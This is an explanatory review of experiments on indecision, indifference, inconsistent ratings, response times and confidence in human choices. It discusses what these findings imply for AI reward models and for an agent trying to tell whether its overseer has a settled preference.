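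The two groups combined in these totals differed greatly. Incomplete preferences gave the best fit for 16 of the 138 people who had to choose (12%) and for 44 of the 135 who could defer (33%). A complete ranking gave the best fit for 44% of the first group and 22% of the second. Some people whose forced choices look like a complete ranking therefore probably don't have one, although the two groups took part in different years, so the option to defer may not be the only difference between them.

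The same person could be indifferent about some options and undecided about others. For 37 of the participants who could defer, the best model had people put off a choice whenever no option was at least as good as all the rest. The rankings that Gerasimou recovered for 30 of them included both indifference and indecision. This suggests that an agent should judge whether its overseer is undecided on each question separately, rather than treat indecision as a fixed trait.

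Some participants may have been forming a view as they went along. Gerasimou fitted the models separately to the first 25 decisions and the next 25. In the group that could defer, the models explained the choices of 74 people well. Of these, 17 moved from an incomplete ranking to a complete one, and eight moved the other way. The same model fitted only 15 people in both halves and overall, so 25 decisions may be too few to classify anyone reliably.

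### A coin flip between two kidney patients

People may also decline to choose for moral reasons, which hardly arise with gift cards and small gambles. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) studied this using kidney allocation, with each patient described by age, drinks per week and number of young dependents. In a pilot with 15 questions, 60 people had to choose a patient, while another 62 could instead answer "flip a coin to decide who receives the kidney".

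The researchers tested the common assumption that people who choose a coin flip are indifferent between the patients. If they are, those who would have chosen the coin but had to pick a patient should have split evenly. For each question, the researchers called the patient with more votes the majority patient. In the group that could choose a coin flip, majority patients received 581 votes, the other patients received 74, and the coin received 275. In the group that had to pick a patient, majority patients received 83% of the votes, compared with the 77% they would have received in the first group if the coin's votes had been split evenly.

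If the groups were otherwise alike, and the coin only drew votes from people who would have picked somebody, then about 71% of the coin's votes would have gone to the patients the majority favored in a forced choice. So many people who chose the coin probably had a leaning they preferred not to act on. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. Participants who had to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most of those who could flip a coin preferred to do that.

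These participants may well have had a settled view that one drink a week shouldn't decide who gets a kidney. Someone who answers "Flip a coin" can be sure that this is how the patients should be treated, while "I can't decide" describes the participant's own state of mind. A survey that offers only one of these answers can't distinguish people who are sure about flipping a coin from people who are undecided, so an agent that wants to know whether its overseer is undecided would need to offer both.

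In a larger study, McElfresh and colleagues compared several explanations of when people prefer a coin flip. In the simplest, the coin becomes more attractive as the patients become closer in overall value:

P(coin) = exp(λ) / (exp(d) + exp(−d) + exp(λ))

Here d is the difference in value between the patients, and λ is how willing the person is to leave the choice to chance. A person with a λ of 1 would choose the coin 58% of the time if the patients were equal and 27% of the time if d were 2. The other explanations replace closeness with a different reason for declining to choose. The researchers fitted each model to half of each person's 40 answers and tested it on the other half. The table covers the 106 people who used the coin at least once.

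| Model | When the person tends to prefer a coin | People it fitted best |
|---|---|---|
| Small difference | The patients are close in overall value | 29 |
| Large difference | The patients are far apart in overall value | 11 |
| Both good | Both patients have strong claims | 22 |
| Both poor | Neither patient has a strong claim | 8 |
| Conflict | Neither patient is better on every feature | 0 |
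| Random | At a fixed rate, whoever the patients are | 1 |
| Standard logit | No specific reason | 5 |
| Neural network | Whatever pattern it finds in the answers | 30 |

The random model was the best fit for only one person, so people's use of the coin depended on who the patients were. Near-indifference was the best explanation for 27% of people, and reluctance to choose between two patients with strong claims was the best for another 21%. These labels are tentative, because each is based on 20 answers and the leading models predicted new answers almost equally well. The neural network was the best fit for more people than any other model, but for the typical participant it predicted new answers slightly worse than the random model. The conflict model's failure is weak evidence against incomparability, since in that model a person wants one patient to be better on age, drinking and dependents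 all at once.

### Hedging or noise

Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that most of their students wanted to randomise. If so, these students should have liked the mixtures they created. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney (2026) tested this online with 900 people by offering participants their own mixtures back.

In the first part of the experiment, participants set the chances of playing each of two gambles, either directly or through repeated choices. Suppose someone gives the first gamble a 70% chance. In the second part, they divide the chances again, this time between the first gamble and the 70–30 mixture. If they chose the mixture because they liked it best, they should now put all the weight on it, though Adeney also accepts 90% or more. If the 70% instead reflected an unsteady preference for the first gamble, they should lean towards that gamble, since the mixture gives them a smaller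 chance of playing it. Participants who didn't know what they wanted could skip the question and accept a substitute gamble, which Adeney had chosen in advance but did not show them.

Participants skipped 10–15% of the first-part questions. About half of the remaining answers put all the weight on one gamble. Of the answers that mixed the gambles, 75–80% fitted the noisy-preference explanation, and fewer than 15% of observations fitted a taste for mixtures. Adeney concludes that people are generally better off with the option they choose most often than with a mixture that matches how often they choose each one.

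This is good evidence that people rarely want the mixture for its own sake. The evidence for noise is weaker, because a participant counts as noisy just by leaning the same way in both parts, which someone answering at random would do about half the time. Significantly more participants did so than random answers would produce, but a participant who deliberately mixes their choices in proportion to how much they like each gamble would also lean the same way twice. The skip option may also understate indecision, because people who dislike surprises would be reluctant to accept an unknown substitute.

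"Noise" in this sense also covers much more than lapses. Adeney includes random utility theory, in which a person's tastes change from one choice to the next and each choice follows the taste of the moment. Such a person makes no mistakes, but may have no answer that they would stand by tomorrow. So even if most mixing is noise, that doesn't show that people have settled preferences.

The results of the two experiments conflict less than their conclusions do. Because Agranov and Ortoleva announced the repeats, it is unlikely that most of their students had simply forgotten or slipped. Adeney's results also make it unlikely that most people who mix are getting something they value. Many people may knowingly spread their choices when nothing seems clearly better, out of habit or a vague sense that spreading them is safer, and then find they have no use for the result.

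When an overseer goes back and forth between two options, an agent will therefore usually guess better by picking the one she chooses more often than by picking at random in proportion to her past choices. If she has chosen each about equally often, the agent can't use her record to decide, but it could ask whether she would be content with a coin toss. A charity director who shrugs and agrees to a coin toss over the annual report's photograph is probably close to indifferent. If she objects to the coin toss but still can't choose, she may want more time or another draft to look at.

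## Ratings of chatbot answers when the wording changes

Developers collect people's ratings or comparisons of chatbot answers and train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

This only works as intended if the ratings reflect preferences that people hold. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the ratings often don't. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, but they are more worried about questions of value, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral.

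Their worry comes from survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave more or less random answers. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman later showed that people choose differently when they read "90% survival rate" than when they read "10% mortality rate". This is an example of framing sensitivity, in which people's answers change when only the wording or order of an equivalent question changes.

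### Four kinds of rating

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four categories and propose a test of consistency for each.

| Category | What lies behind the rating | Result that points to it | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attitude | The person has no view, but the task requires an answer | The score changes when the same item comes up again | Leave the rating out or give it less weight |
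| Constructed preference | The person puts together a judgment from whatever stands out at the time | The score changes when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't | Improve the question and interpret the rating with caution |
| Measurement artefact | The person misread the item, misunderstood the scale or hurried | The answer changes when the options appear in a different order | Fix the task or screen the raters |
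| Genuine preference | The person's own values or tastes | The score survives all these changes and fits the person's related answers | Train on the rating |

The first two categories are kinds of unsettled answer, and many constructed preferences are probably unformed views. Measurement artefacts include lapses. None of the four categories corresponds to near-indifference or incomparability.

The tests overlap because someone with no attitude towards an item may well change their score when a researcher rewords it, just as they would have if the wording had stayed the same. Before attributing a change to the wording, a researcher needs to know how much scores change without any rewording.

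### Two requests about a reactor

The rewording test used ratings that Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) collected for *PluriHarms*. They asked 100 people in the United States how harmful it would be for an AI assistant to help with each of 150 requests, on a scale from 0 to 100. Everyone rated all the requests in random order in one session, which typically took about an hour.

Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find seven pairs of similar requests, and one researcher judged three of the pairs to be equivalent. In 281 cases, the same person had rated answers to both requests in one of those three pairs. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of these cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%.

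In the most striking case, one person rated two requests about a nuclear reactor 100 and 0. The request rated 100 asked for steps to override the boron controls and raise the reactor's reactivity quickly while ignoring alarms. The request rated 0 asked for a plan to get the most power out of a reactor by changing boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

Ghafouri and colleagues attribute this to wording because they consider the two requests equally dangerous. But people rated the first request worse on average, with a score of 79.6 compared with 64.7 for the second. A framing effect could produce this gap, but so could a difference in substance, because a plant engineer might want to get more power out of a reactor. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original request, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two. If both reactor requests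 came from the same original, the model wrote them to differ in harm.

The second pair were requests for help reverse-engineering an app to find its weaknesses. One version mentioned "a security researcher" and the other came from someone studying penetration testing (breaking into systems with permission). The average scores were close, at 48.2 and 49.3, but 22.2% of people scored the two versions more than 30 points apart. People may have reacted to different phrases or been unsure where such a request belongs on the scale.

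Nobody rated the same request twice, so the data can't separate these explanations. The third pair, two questions about the education of executives at the bank Goldman Sachs, is a poor baseline. Only 5% of people gave the two questions scores more than 30 points apart, but both averaged 6.2, which is so close to zero that it leaves little room for large differences. The two questions are also about different facts that happen to be equally harmless. Without this pair, the share of differences above 30 points rises from 16.7% to 23%.

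The paper also reports that 240 of 673 pairs of ratings (36%) were at least 15 points apart, a broader figure that includes the four pairs the researcher expected people to rate differently. In 106 of the 240 cases, people scored the supposedly worse request more than 15 points higher, as the researcher expected. In 31 cases they did the reverse. For example, one person gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the person had no attitude, but concede that the person may have misunderstood the scale.

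### The same greeting rated 10, 50 and 100

For repeated items, Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. PRISM covers 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. People rated the models' answers with a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100, which the raters did not see.

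Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where someone's scores for the same answer, from the same model to the same message, differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as no attitude, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine preference that was not yet fully formed.

In one of the 25, a person wrote "Hello", got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and rated the exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A typical constructed preference involved a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model, which the same person rated 87 and 54. The answer could seem either balanced or evasive. In one of the artefacts, the model only repeated the person's question, and the person rated this 47 one time and 1 the other. The single genuine preference involved an answer that agreed with a political statement, which the person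 rated 63 and 85.

The researchers selected these cases because they were inconsistent, so the results don't show how common any of the four categories is among ratings in general. A looser search found 683 pairs of similar items, and the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them (20%). Requiring the model's answers to be identical eliminated 70 of those 136, so we don't know how often people change their scores on identical items.

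The repetition test didn't sort the cases into categories either, since all 44 had failed it. The researchers sorted them by judging factors such as the type of content, the quality of the answer, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and other generic content as "no attitude", along with seven of the eight factual cases and none of the other 18. Ghafouri and colleagues see this pattern as evidence that the categories are meaningful, but their coding rules made it very likely. Under those rules, someone with no view about Kanye West would probably still have counted as having a constructed preference.

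The person who wrote "Hello" may have had a settled view that the reply was fine but not known where "fine" belongs on the slider. A score of 50 could mean that the reply was unremarkable, and 100 that nothing was wrong with it, though 10 is harder to explain. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the slider adds noise to each person's ratings because using it takes more thought than picking a favourite.

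Some of the repeated ratings may have been made at the same time. After the opening message, PRISM participants saw two answers from the same model side by side. If the answers were identical, a participant might have given them different scores just to choose one. The filtering steps that Ghafouri and colleagues list would not have removed such cases. These steps also did not require the earlier conversations to match, although a polite closing message may deserve a lower score after a bad conversation than after a good one.

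### Leaving out inconsistent raters

If inconsistent ratings were random errors around a true value, they would mostly cancel out in an average. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that they don't. They grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and measured how widely each person's ratings varied within a theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance within the theme / variance expected in a random set of the same person's ratings

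They then split the raters at the median level of inconsistency. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Across all raters, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65.

This ratio isn't based on repeated or reworded requests, and it can make a careful rater look inconsistent. Suppose one person gives 5 to a question about securing their own phone and 90 to one about tracking a stranger's phone. Another gives 80 to both because they worry about anything to do with privacy. The first person's ratings vary more within the theme, but the two requests plainly differ. If the first person judges every request on its details and ignores the theme, their ratio will be close to 1, which the paper interprets as a sign of weak or absent preferences. People who disapprove of whole topics would have low ratios and probably give higher harm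 ratings too, so this could account for some of the 13 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out the most inconsistent raters reverses the majority judgment on 18.6% of requests. They simulated this by repeatedly drawing five raters and counting a request as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. The majority changed on 17 of the 150 requests when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. If so, filtering out the less consistent half changes only about 11% of judgments. Some of those changes are probably due to chance, because drawing from any random half of the raters would change the majority on a few borderline requests.

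As noted in the paper, it is still unknown whether filtering would produce a better reward model. The raters it removes are also the more permissive ones. If their permissiveness reflects their real views, the remaining ratings would exaggerate how harmful people find these requests.

### Inattention and noise

Careless rating could explain many of these results, though Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks and rated clear-cut items consistently. They add that the inconsistencies depend on wording and type of content, which carelessness alone would not explain.

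The PluriHarms raters were reading most of the time. Li and colleagues excluded eight people who failed at least one of three attention checks, and the rest gave average scores of 92 to clearly harmful requests and 7 to clearly harmless ones. But three checks will catch someone who has stopped reading but can miss someone who skims an occasional request. The link with content type doesn't rule out lapses in attention either, since people are probably most careless about items that seem to matter little, such as greetings.

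Another objection is that a better statistical model could absorb the inconsistency by estimating how noisy each person and each item is. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist, and that if someone prefers one answer in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference. They reply first that the categories need different treatment, because a rating from someone with no attitude contains no information about values, whereas a constructed preference contains some as long as the wording stays fixed. They also reply that inconsistent raters lean towards permissive judgments, while standard models are built for errors in both directions.

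The first reply is more convincing, especially for an agent that can ask questions. The second reply depends on the doubtful inconsistency ratio. Suppose two overseers each approve the same payment half the time. One approves it whenever the agent calls it a "contribution" and refuses when the agent calls it a "fee", while the other's answers follow no pattern. A simple noise model would treat the two overseers alike. The agent could show the first overseer both wordings and ask which answer she stands by, but the wording would not help it understand the second overseer.

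### Strong and weak preferences after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a more direct test of whether people repeat their preferences. Participants compared two chatbot answers to a question from their own chat history. One of the answers drew on personal information about them. They could say that one answer was "much better" or "slightly better", or that the two were about the same. The researchers chose pairs of answers that differed substantially.

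Ten people returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They repeated their choice in 73.9% of comparisons where they had originally called an answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better".

With so few people and comparisons, the gap between strong and weak preferences could easily be chance. But it is consistent with the kidney-allocation studies, where people wavered most on close calls. Participants stated the strength of their preference the first time, so an agent could collect the same information without asking twice. It would still have to allow for changes in strong preferences, since about a quarter of them were not repeated three days later.

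The researchers considered the weak preferences too unreliable and tested their reward model only on the strong ones, where it predicted 72.8% of choices. People repeated 73.9% of their strong preferences, but a predictor could be right more often than that. If people depart from their usual answer at random about 15% of the time, two of their answers will match about 74% of the time, while a predictor that knew everyone's usual answer would be right about 85% of the time. On these rough figures, the reward model made errors partly because people were inconsistent and partly because it had not fully learned their preferences.

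Asking in a different way can also change the answer. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited PRISM participants back two years later, and 530 took part. In each trial, participants talked to four models, then rated and ranked the conversations. The top-rated model was also the top-ranked one in only 68.8% of trials, even though participants were judging conversations they had just had.

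Their general views appeared much steadier. When shown the description of good AI behaviour they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Someone can have a settled view of what makes a good assistant and still be unsure which of two conversations was better. But people easily agree with their own past statements. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's stated preferences between pieces of text, and people missed 91% of the swaps.

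If people readily accept a preference they never expressed, their agreement is weak evidence that they have a settled answer. If an agent shows its overseer one of her past answers and asks her to confirm it, she may say yes whatever her view is. Showing her two conflicting answers avoids this problem, because she can't agree with both.

### A steady answer to a different question

A rater can pass every test of consistency and still mislead an agent. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. The three are answering different questions, but each may have a settled view and give the same scores next week, in any order and under any wording that preserves their understanding of the word.

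Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave PRISM participants no guidelines on what makes an answer good. That is sensible when researchers want to learn what people care about, but it makes disagreements harder to interpret, because two people may have different values or may merely be using a word differently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest personalising the AI in the first case and rewriting the question in the second.

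With a single overseer, there may be no disagreement to reveal the problem. Suppose an assistant drafts letters for a charity director and asks after each one whether the draft was helpful. She says "yes" whenever it saves her some typing, even if she then rewrites the main point. The assistant soon predicts her answers almost perfectly and concludes that she approves of what the letters say.

Asking more questions of the same kind would only make the assistant more certain of its mistake. With many raters, researchers can look for items that two groups answer differently even though they agree on related items, or interview people about how they understood the question. The director's assistant can compare its drafts with the letters she sends, or ask her what made a particular draft helpful.

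## What slow answers reveal

An agent can time its overseer's answers without asking her anything extra. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, give the example of Anne and Bob, who would both rather have $40 in two weeks than $25 today. Anne decides in five seconds and Bob in ten. Other things being equal, Anne probably has the stronger preference, and Bob is closer to indifference.

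To test this, they analysed several experiments that recorded people's response times. In one, 39 people at Ohio State University answered 138 questions twice, each time choosing between a sure sum and a 50:50 gamble. Choices that people later reversed had taken a median of 2.36 seconds the first time, compared with 1.4 seconds for choices they repeated. In another, 41 people had three seconds to choose between $25 now and a larger sum later. The median was 1.36 seconds for choices they later reversed and 1.17 seconds for those they repeated. Slower choices were still more likely to be reversed after the researchers allowed for how close the two options were in estimated value.

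A slow answer is therefore some evidence, though fairly weak, that the overseer would not repeat it. Konovalov and Krajbich estimated each person's preferences from all their choices and split the choices at the person's median response time. In the gambling experiment, 20% of the slower choices went against the person's estimated preferences, compared with 11% of the faster ones. Most slow choices were still consistent with those preferences, and about a third of the inconsistent choices were fast.

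Very slow answers reveal more, because they occurred almost only when people were close to indifference, whereas quick answers occurred at every strength of preference. The researchers took each person's slowest 10% of choices, worked out what preferences would have made the person indifferent each time, and averaged the results. These estimates did not use what people had chosen, yet they correlated with choice-based estimates at 0.44 to 0.71.

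### The drift-diffusion model

Psychologists often explain this pattern with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options and keeps a running total, which starts at zero. They choose the first option if the total reaches a barrier at a, and the second if it reaches a barrier at −a. The total moves towards the preferred option at an average rate v, so v measures the strength of the preference. The distance a measures caution, because a cautious person wants more evidence before answering. Noise sometimes carries the total to the wrong barrier. If the noise has a standard size of 1, then

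P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

where P is the probability of choosing the first option and tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. With no preference (v = 0), P is 50% and the mean time is a². The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with 2a as carefulness, so choices alone reveal only the product of a and v.

| Person | a | v | Chooses first option | Mean decision time |
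|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, weak preference | 1 | 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 |
| Hasty, stronger preference | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.25 |
| Careful, no preference | 1 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Careful, stronger preference | 1 | 0.4 | 69% | 0.95 |
| Careful, strong preference | 1 | 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| Careful, very strong preference | 1 | 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |
| Very careful, clear preference | 2 | 1 | 98% | 1.93 |

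The first two people make the same choices equally often, but the first takes four times as long. An agent that records both choices and times can tell them apart. If it scores each choice as +1 or −1, the average score divided by the average time equals v/a, which is about 0.2 for the first person and about 0.8 for the second. Their choice rates show that av is 0.2 for both, so the agent can solve the two equations for each person's a and v.

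However, almost all of the fourfold difference comes from caution. When a careful person's preference doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, their mean response time falls only from 0.99 to 0.95. An agent would need thousands of timings to detect such a small change, because individual times vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 80% of the mean when the person has no preference. The agent can therefore use response times to detect hasty answering, but can hardly use them to tell a weak preference from none.

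Response times are more useful when preferences are strong. A person with a preference of 2 and a person with a preference of 4 both choose the first option nearly every time, so their choices look alike, but the person with the stronger preference answers in about half the time.

### A result that does not depend on the noise

The drift-diffusion model assumes a particular kind of noise. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021; earlier version 2018) proved that response times can reveal a preference without any assumption about the shape of the noise. They do assume that each option has a fixed value to the person, and that noise shifts the perceived difference in value from moment to moment but averages out to zero. The person picks whichever option seems better at the time, and answers faster the bigger the difference seems.

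Under these assumptions, we can't tell from choice rates alone which option has the higher underlying value. In one of their examples, someone whose appetite for risk varies chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of winning 20. They take the sure payment 60% of the time, but the gamble is worth slightly more to them on average because they value it very highly when they are more willing to take risks.

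Times can resolve some of these cases. Suppose the charity director has compared two photographs, A and B, many times. The agent lines up her answers from fastest to slowest and counts the choices of each photograph up to any given time. If A is level or ahead at every cut-off, its underlying value to her must be at least as high as B's. In symbols, the condition is

F_B(t) ≤ (p / (1 − p)) × F_A(t) for every time t

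where p is the share of her answers that choose A, and F_A(t) and F_B(t) are the shares of her A and B answers that she gives within time t. In the gambling example, the fastest answers all favour the gamble, while most answers overall favour the sure payment. Neither option leads throughout, so the test gives no verdict and avoids the wrong one.

If people decide as the drift-diffusion model describes, the test always finds the right preference. If we also assume that the noise is symmetric, response times can reveal preferences between options that the person has never compared. Someone who is slow to choose a third photograph over A but quick to choose it over B probably prefers A to B. "Slow" and "quick" refer to a particular percentile of the response times, which depends on how often the person made each choice.

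The test's main drawback for an agent is repetition, since few overseers would answer the same question dozens of times, and those who did would start to remember their answers. A revealed preference also isn't the same as a settled answer. The gambler's underlying preference is an average over changing moods, and in a cautious mood they might well refuse to endorse it.

### Learning from simulated and real response times

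Developers who train AI on human comparisons usually learn which answer a person prefers but not by how much. Response times could indicate how strong the preference is, although much of the evidence for this comes from simulated people.

In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) simulated all their choices and response times with the drift-diffusion model. Their method estimates people's preferences and how long each comparison should take, then uses the recorded times to correct the preference estimate. They designed the correction to tolerate small errors in the expected times. They proved that, for simple linear models of preference, the error from learning on choices alone grows exponentially with preference strength, while their method's error grows much more slowly.

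They also tested the method on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 examples of AI-generated images, using an existing scoring program in place of people. The method had lower error than learning from choices alone. This confirms that it works if people decide as the model describes, but simulations can't show whether they do.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) fitted the drift-diffusion model to the choices and response times of participants in three earlier experiments, then simulated how each participant would answer a learning program's questions. Programs that used response times made fewer mistakes about which option the simulated person liked best. In separate tests on artificial data, response times helped most when preferences were strong and added little when they were weak, as the table above would suggest.

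*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses both simulated and real response times. Its method groups similar comparisons, such as those by the same person, and assumes only that faster answers within a group reflect stronger preferences. It doesn't need an exact formula linking time to preference. With simulated times, it needed 61–83% as much data as the standard Bradley-Terry approach to perform equally well.

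The method performed poorly with real response times. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers, and grouped comparisons by worker and by length of text. They suspect that the times were misleading because workers also had to rate the strength of their preference, judge the answers on separate qualities and justify their choices. When the researchers replaced times with the workers' statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear", accuracy on a separate benchmark was 0.6 percentage points higher than with the standard approach, a gain that could easily be chance. Using agreement among the four workers who judged each comparison raised accuracy by 3.0 points over the standard approach. An agent with one overseer cannot measure such agreement, and several people can agree on an answer that none of them would firmly defend.

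Real response times did help in a simpler task. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one up to a year later. The goal was to learn the group's average preference without knowing who had made which choice. Choices alone can mislead. Suppose nine people slightly prefer the first of two options (v = 0.3) and one strongly prefers the second (v = −4), all with a caution of 1. The first option wins 58% of the choices, although the average preference is for the second. The tenth person's quick answers are a clue to how strongly they feel.

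With 5,000 choices, estimates that used response times had a similarity of 0.998 to the researchers' target, where 1 is a perfect match in direction. Estimates from choices alone levelled off at about 0.994. This is only a modest test, because the gain is small and the target came from people's choices. The method also assumes that everyone is equally cautious. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may differ between people and over time, and an agent needs to measure those differences to tell a weak preference from a hasty answer.

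### Slow answers from firm views, quick answers from none

An overseer may answer slowly because the stakes are high. In the last row of the table, a very careful person with a clear preference takes nearly twice as long as a careful person with none. A director who has already decided to close a branch office may still reread the figures before saying so. Konovalov and Krajbich warn that one researcher could take a long pause as a sign of careful thought, while another could take it to mean that the person has no evidence either way. Their participants mostly took one to three seconds to decide, so the findings may not extend to decisions that people reason through.

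Quick answers aren't a reliable sign of a settled view either. For example, many of Agranov and Ortoleva's students changed their answers to a hard question within seconds. In the drift-diffusion model, a guesser's caution is close to zero, so their answers are fast and split about evenly between the options. The students' quick switches would have looked much like guesses, even when they were deliberate.

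Habit can create the appearance of a preference. The formulas above assume that the running total starts midway between the barriers. Suppose the director has no view about a request but usually approves them, so her total starts halfway to "yes". With a caution of 1, she will say "yes" 75% of the time, and her "yes" answers will take 0.58 on average, compared with 1.25 for "no". "Yes" will lead at every cut-off, so the test from *Time Will Tell* would wrongly conclude that she prefers it. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues recognise that impulses can influence response times independently of what people value.

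Reading time is a more ordinary problem. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), participants took about ten seconds to rate a caption, much of it spent reading, and comparing two captions roughly doubled the reading. Suppose the times in the table above are in seconds and everyone first reads for ten seconds. The first two people would take 10.99 and 10.25 seconds, and a fourfold difference would shrink to 7%. Researchers can subtract a fixed reading time when every question is a pair of pictures, but Sawarni and colleagues point out that the right amount may depend on the text.

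People also work at very different speeds. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared 60 pairs of stories, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The researchers kept one very fast rater's answers because the rater was a professional reader and worked at a steady pace. Excluding fast answers could have removed a careful judge.

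Researchers can correct for some of these differences. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), annotators scored conversations against a rubric. The median time was 4.1 seconds, but the longest was over 24 hours, presumably because someone had left the page open. To limit the effect of breaks, the researchers capped each annotator's times at that annotator's 95th percentile. They then measured each time relative to the annotator's usual pace and took the median across the three annotators who scored each item.

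An agent with one overseer could use the first two of these corrections. It could also compare her response times only on questions of similar length, as Kaufmann and colleagues did, and from similar points in a session, since people speed up with practice. But comparing her only with herself can't correct for stakes, because she takes more care over some questions than others. The agent also needs to know when she started considering the question. If it sends a message at noon and she replies at three, she may have thought about it for anywhere from a few seconds to three hours.

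### Hard choices that are not close

Even with perfectly timed answers, these methods can't identify incomparability. The basic drift-diffusion model places both options on a single scale of value, so it treats every hard choice as near-indifference. *Time Will Tell* makes a similar assumption, and its test classifies a person as indifferent if they choose each option half the time and take equally long over both. Someone torn between a museum and a hike would get the same label as someone choosing between two nearly identical trains. The earlier version of the paper suggests extending the approach to people whose preferences don't form a consistent ranking, but the extension would still assume that they prefer one option in each pair or are indifferent.

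Response times could still make the small-improvement test more informative. The diner chose pie and sorbet equally often, with or without cream on the pie. Those choice rates alone couldn't show whether the diner found the desserts incomparable or paid little attention. An inattentive diner should answer quickly, while one who struggles to compare the desserts should answer slowly with or without the cream. A nearly indifferent diner should favor the pie once it comes with cream, and should answer faster if the cream makes a big enough difference.

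None of these experiments tested this combination. It also wouldn't distinguish incomparability from an unformed view, since a diner who had never tasted sorbet might hesitate just as long.

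## What low confidence reveals

Instead of timing an overseer's answer, an agent can ask how sure she is of it. Researchers usually do this right after a choice, with a slider or a rating scale. Unlike an "I don't know" option, a confidence question gives the agent both a choice and a measure of the overseer's doubt about it. But people can be unsure for many reasons, some of which are compatible with a settled answer.

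### Doubt about one's own best choice

*Cognitive Uncertainty* (Enke and Graeber, 2023) defines cognitive uncertainty as people's doubt about which decision is best by their own standards, given what they know at the time. This differs from doubt about how things will turn out. Someone who buys travel insurance can't know whether they will fall ill, but may be certain that buying it is right for them.

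In one experiment, 500 people valued gambles that paid between $15 and $25 with a stated probability and otherwise nothing. For each gamble, they entered the guaranteed sum they would find equally good. If someone entered $12, the experimenters then asked how certain they were that they "actually value this lottery somewhere between" $11.50 and $12.50. An answer of 70% counts as 30% cognitive uncertainty. People expressed some doubt about 83% of their valuations.

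The main effect was that doubt pulled answers towards the middle. For a gamble that pays $20, Enke and Graeber's regression predicts that people with no doubt will value a 10% chance of winning at about $5.40 and a 90% chance at about $17.10. People with 50% cognitive uncertainty will value them at about $7.20 and $13.60. The same happened when another 500 people estimated probabilities from coloured balls, and when both groups forecast the stock market. Enke and Graeber describe the pattern with a simple formula:

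average answer = λ × best answer + (1 − λ) × default

Here the best answer is the one that suits the person's preferences, the default is the middling answer they would give without thinking, and λ is lower when the question is harder for them. The formula fits someone who starts from the default and adjusts too little. It also fits someone who works out the best answer with probability λ and otherwise picks at random. In either case, a middling rating may come from an overseer with a moderate view or from one who doesn't know.

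Part of this doubt is about the calculation. When Enke and Graeber replaced probabilities with sums, such as (7 × 6 / 2 − 11)% for 10%, people became less certain and their answers moved further towards the middle, though the gambles were the same and people's attitudes to risk had presumably not changed. Enke and Graeber designed the measure to cover many sources of doubt, including uncertainty about one's preferences and difficulty with the numbers, so a low score alone can't show which is responsible.

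### Whether doubt predicts a changed answer

If low confidence is a sign of an unsettled answer, people should change the answers they're unsure of more than the ones they're sure of. They do, but the link is weak. When Enke and Graeber repeated some of the gambles, the correlation between people's stated doubt and how much their answers changed was 0.27. For the probability estimates, the correlation was 0.30.

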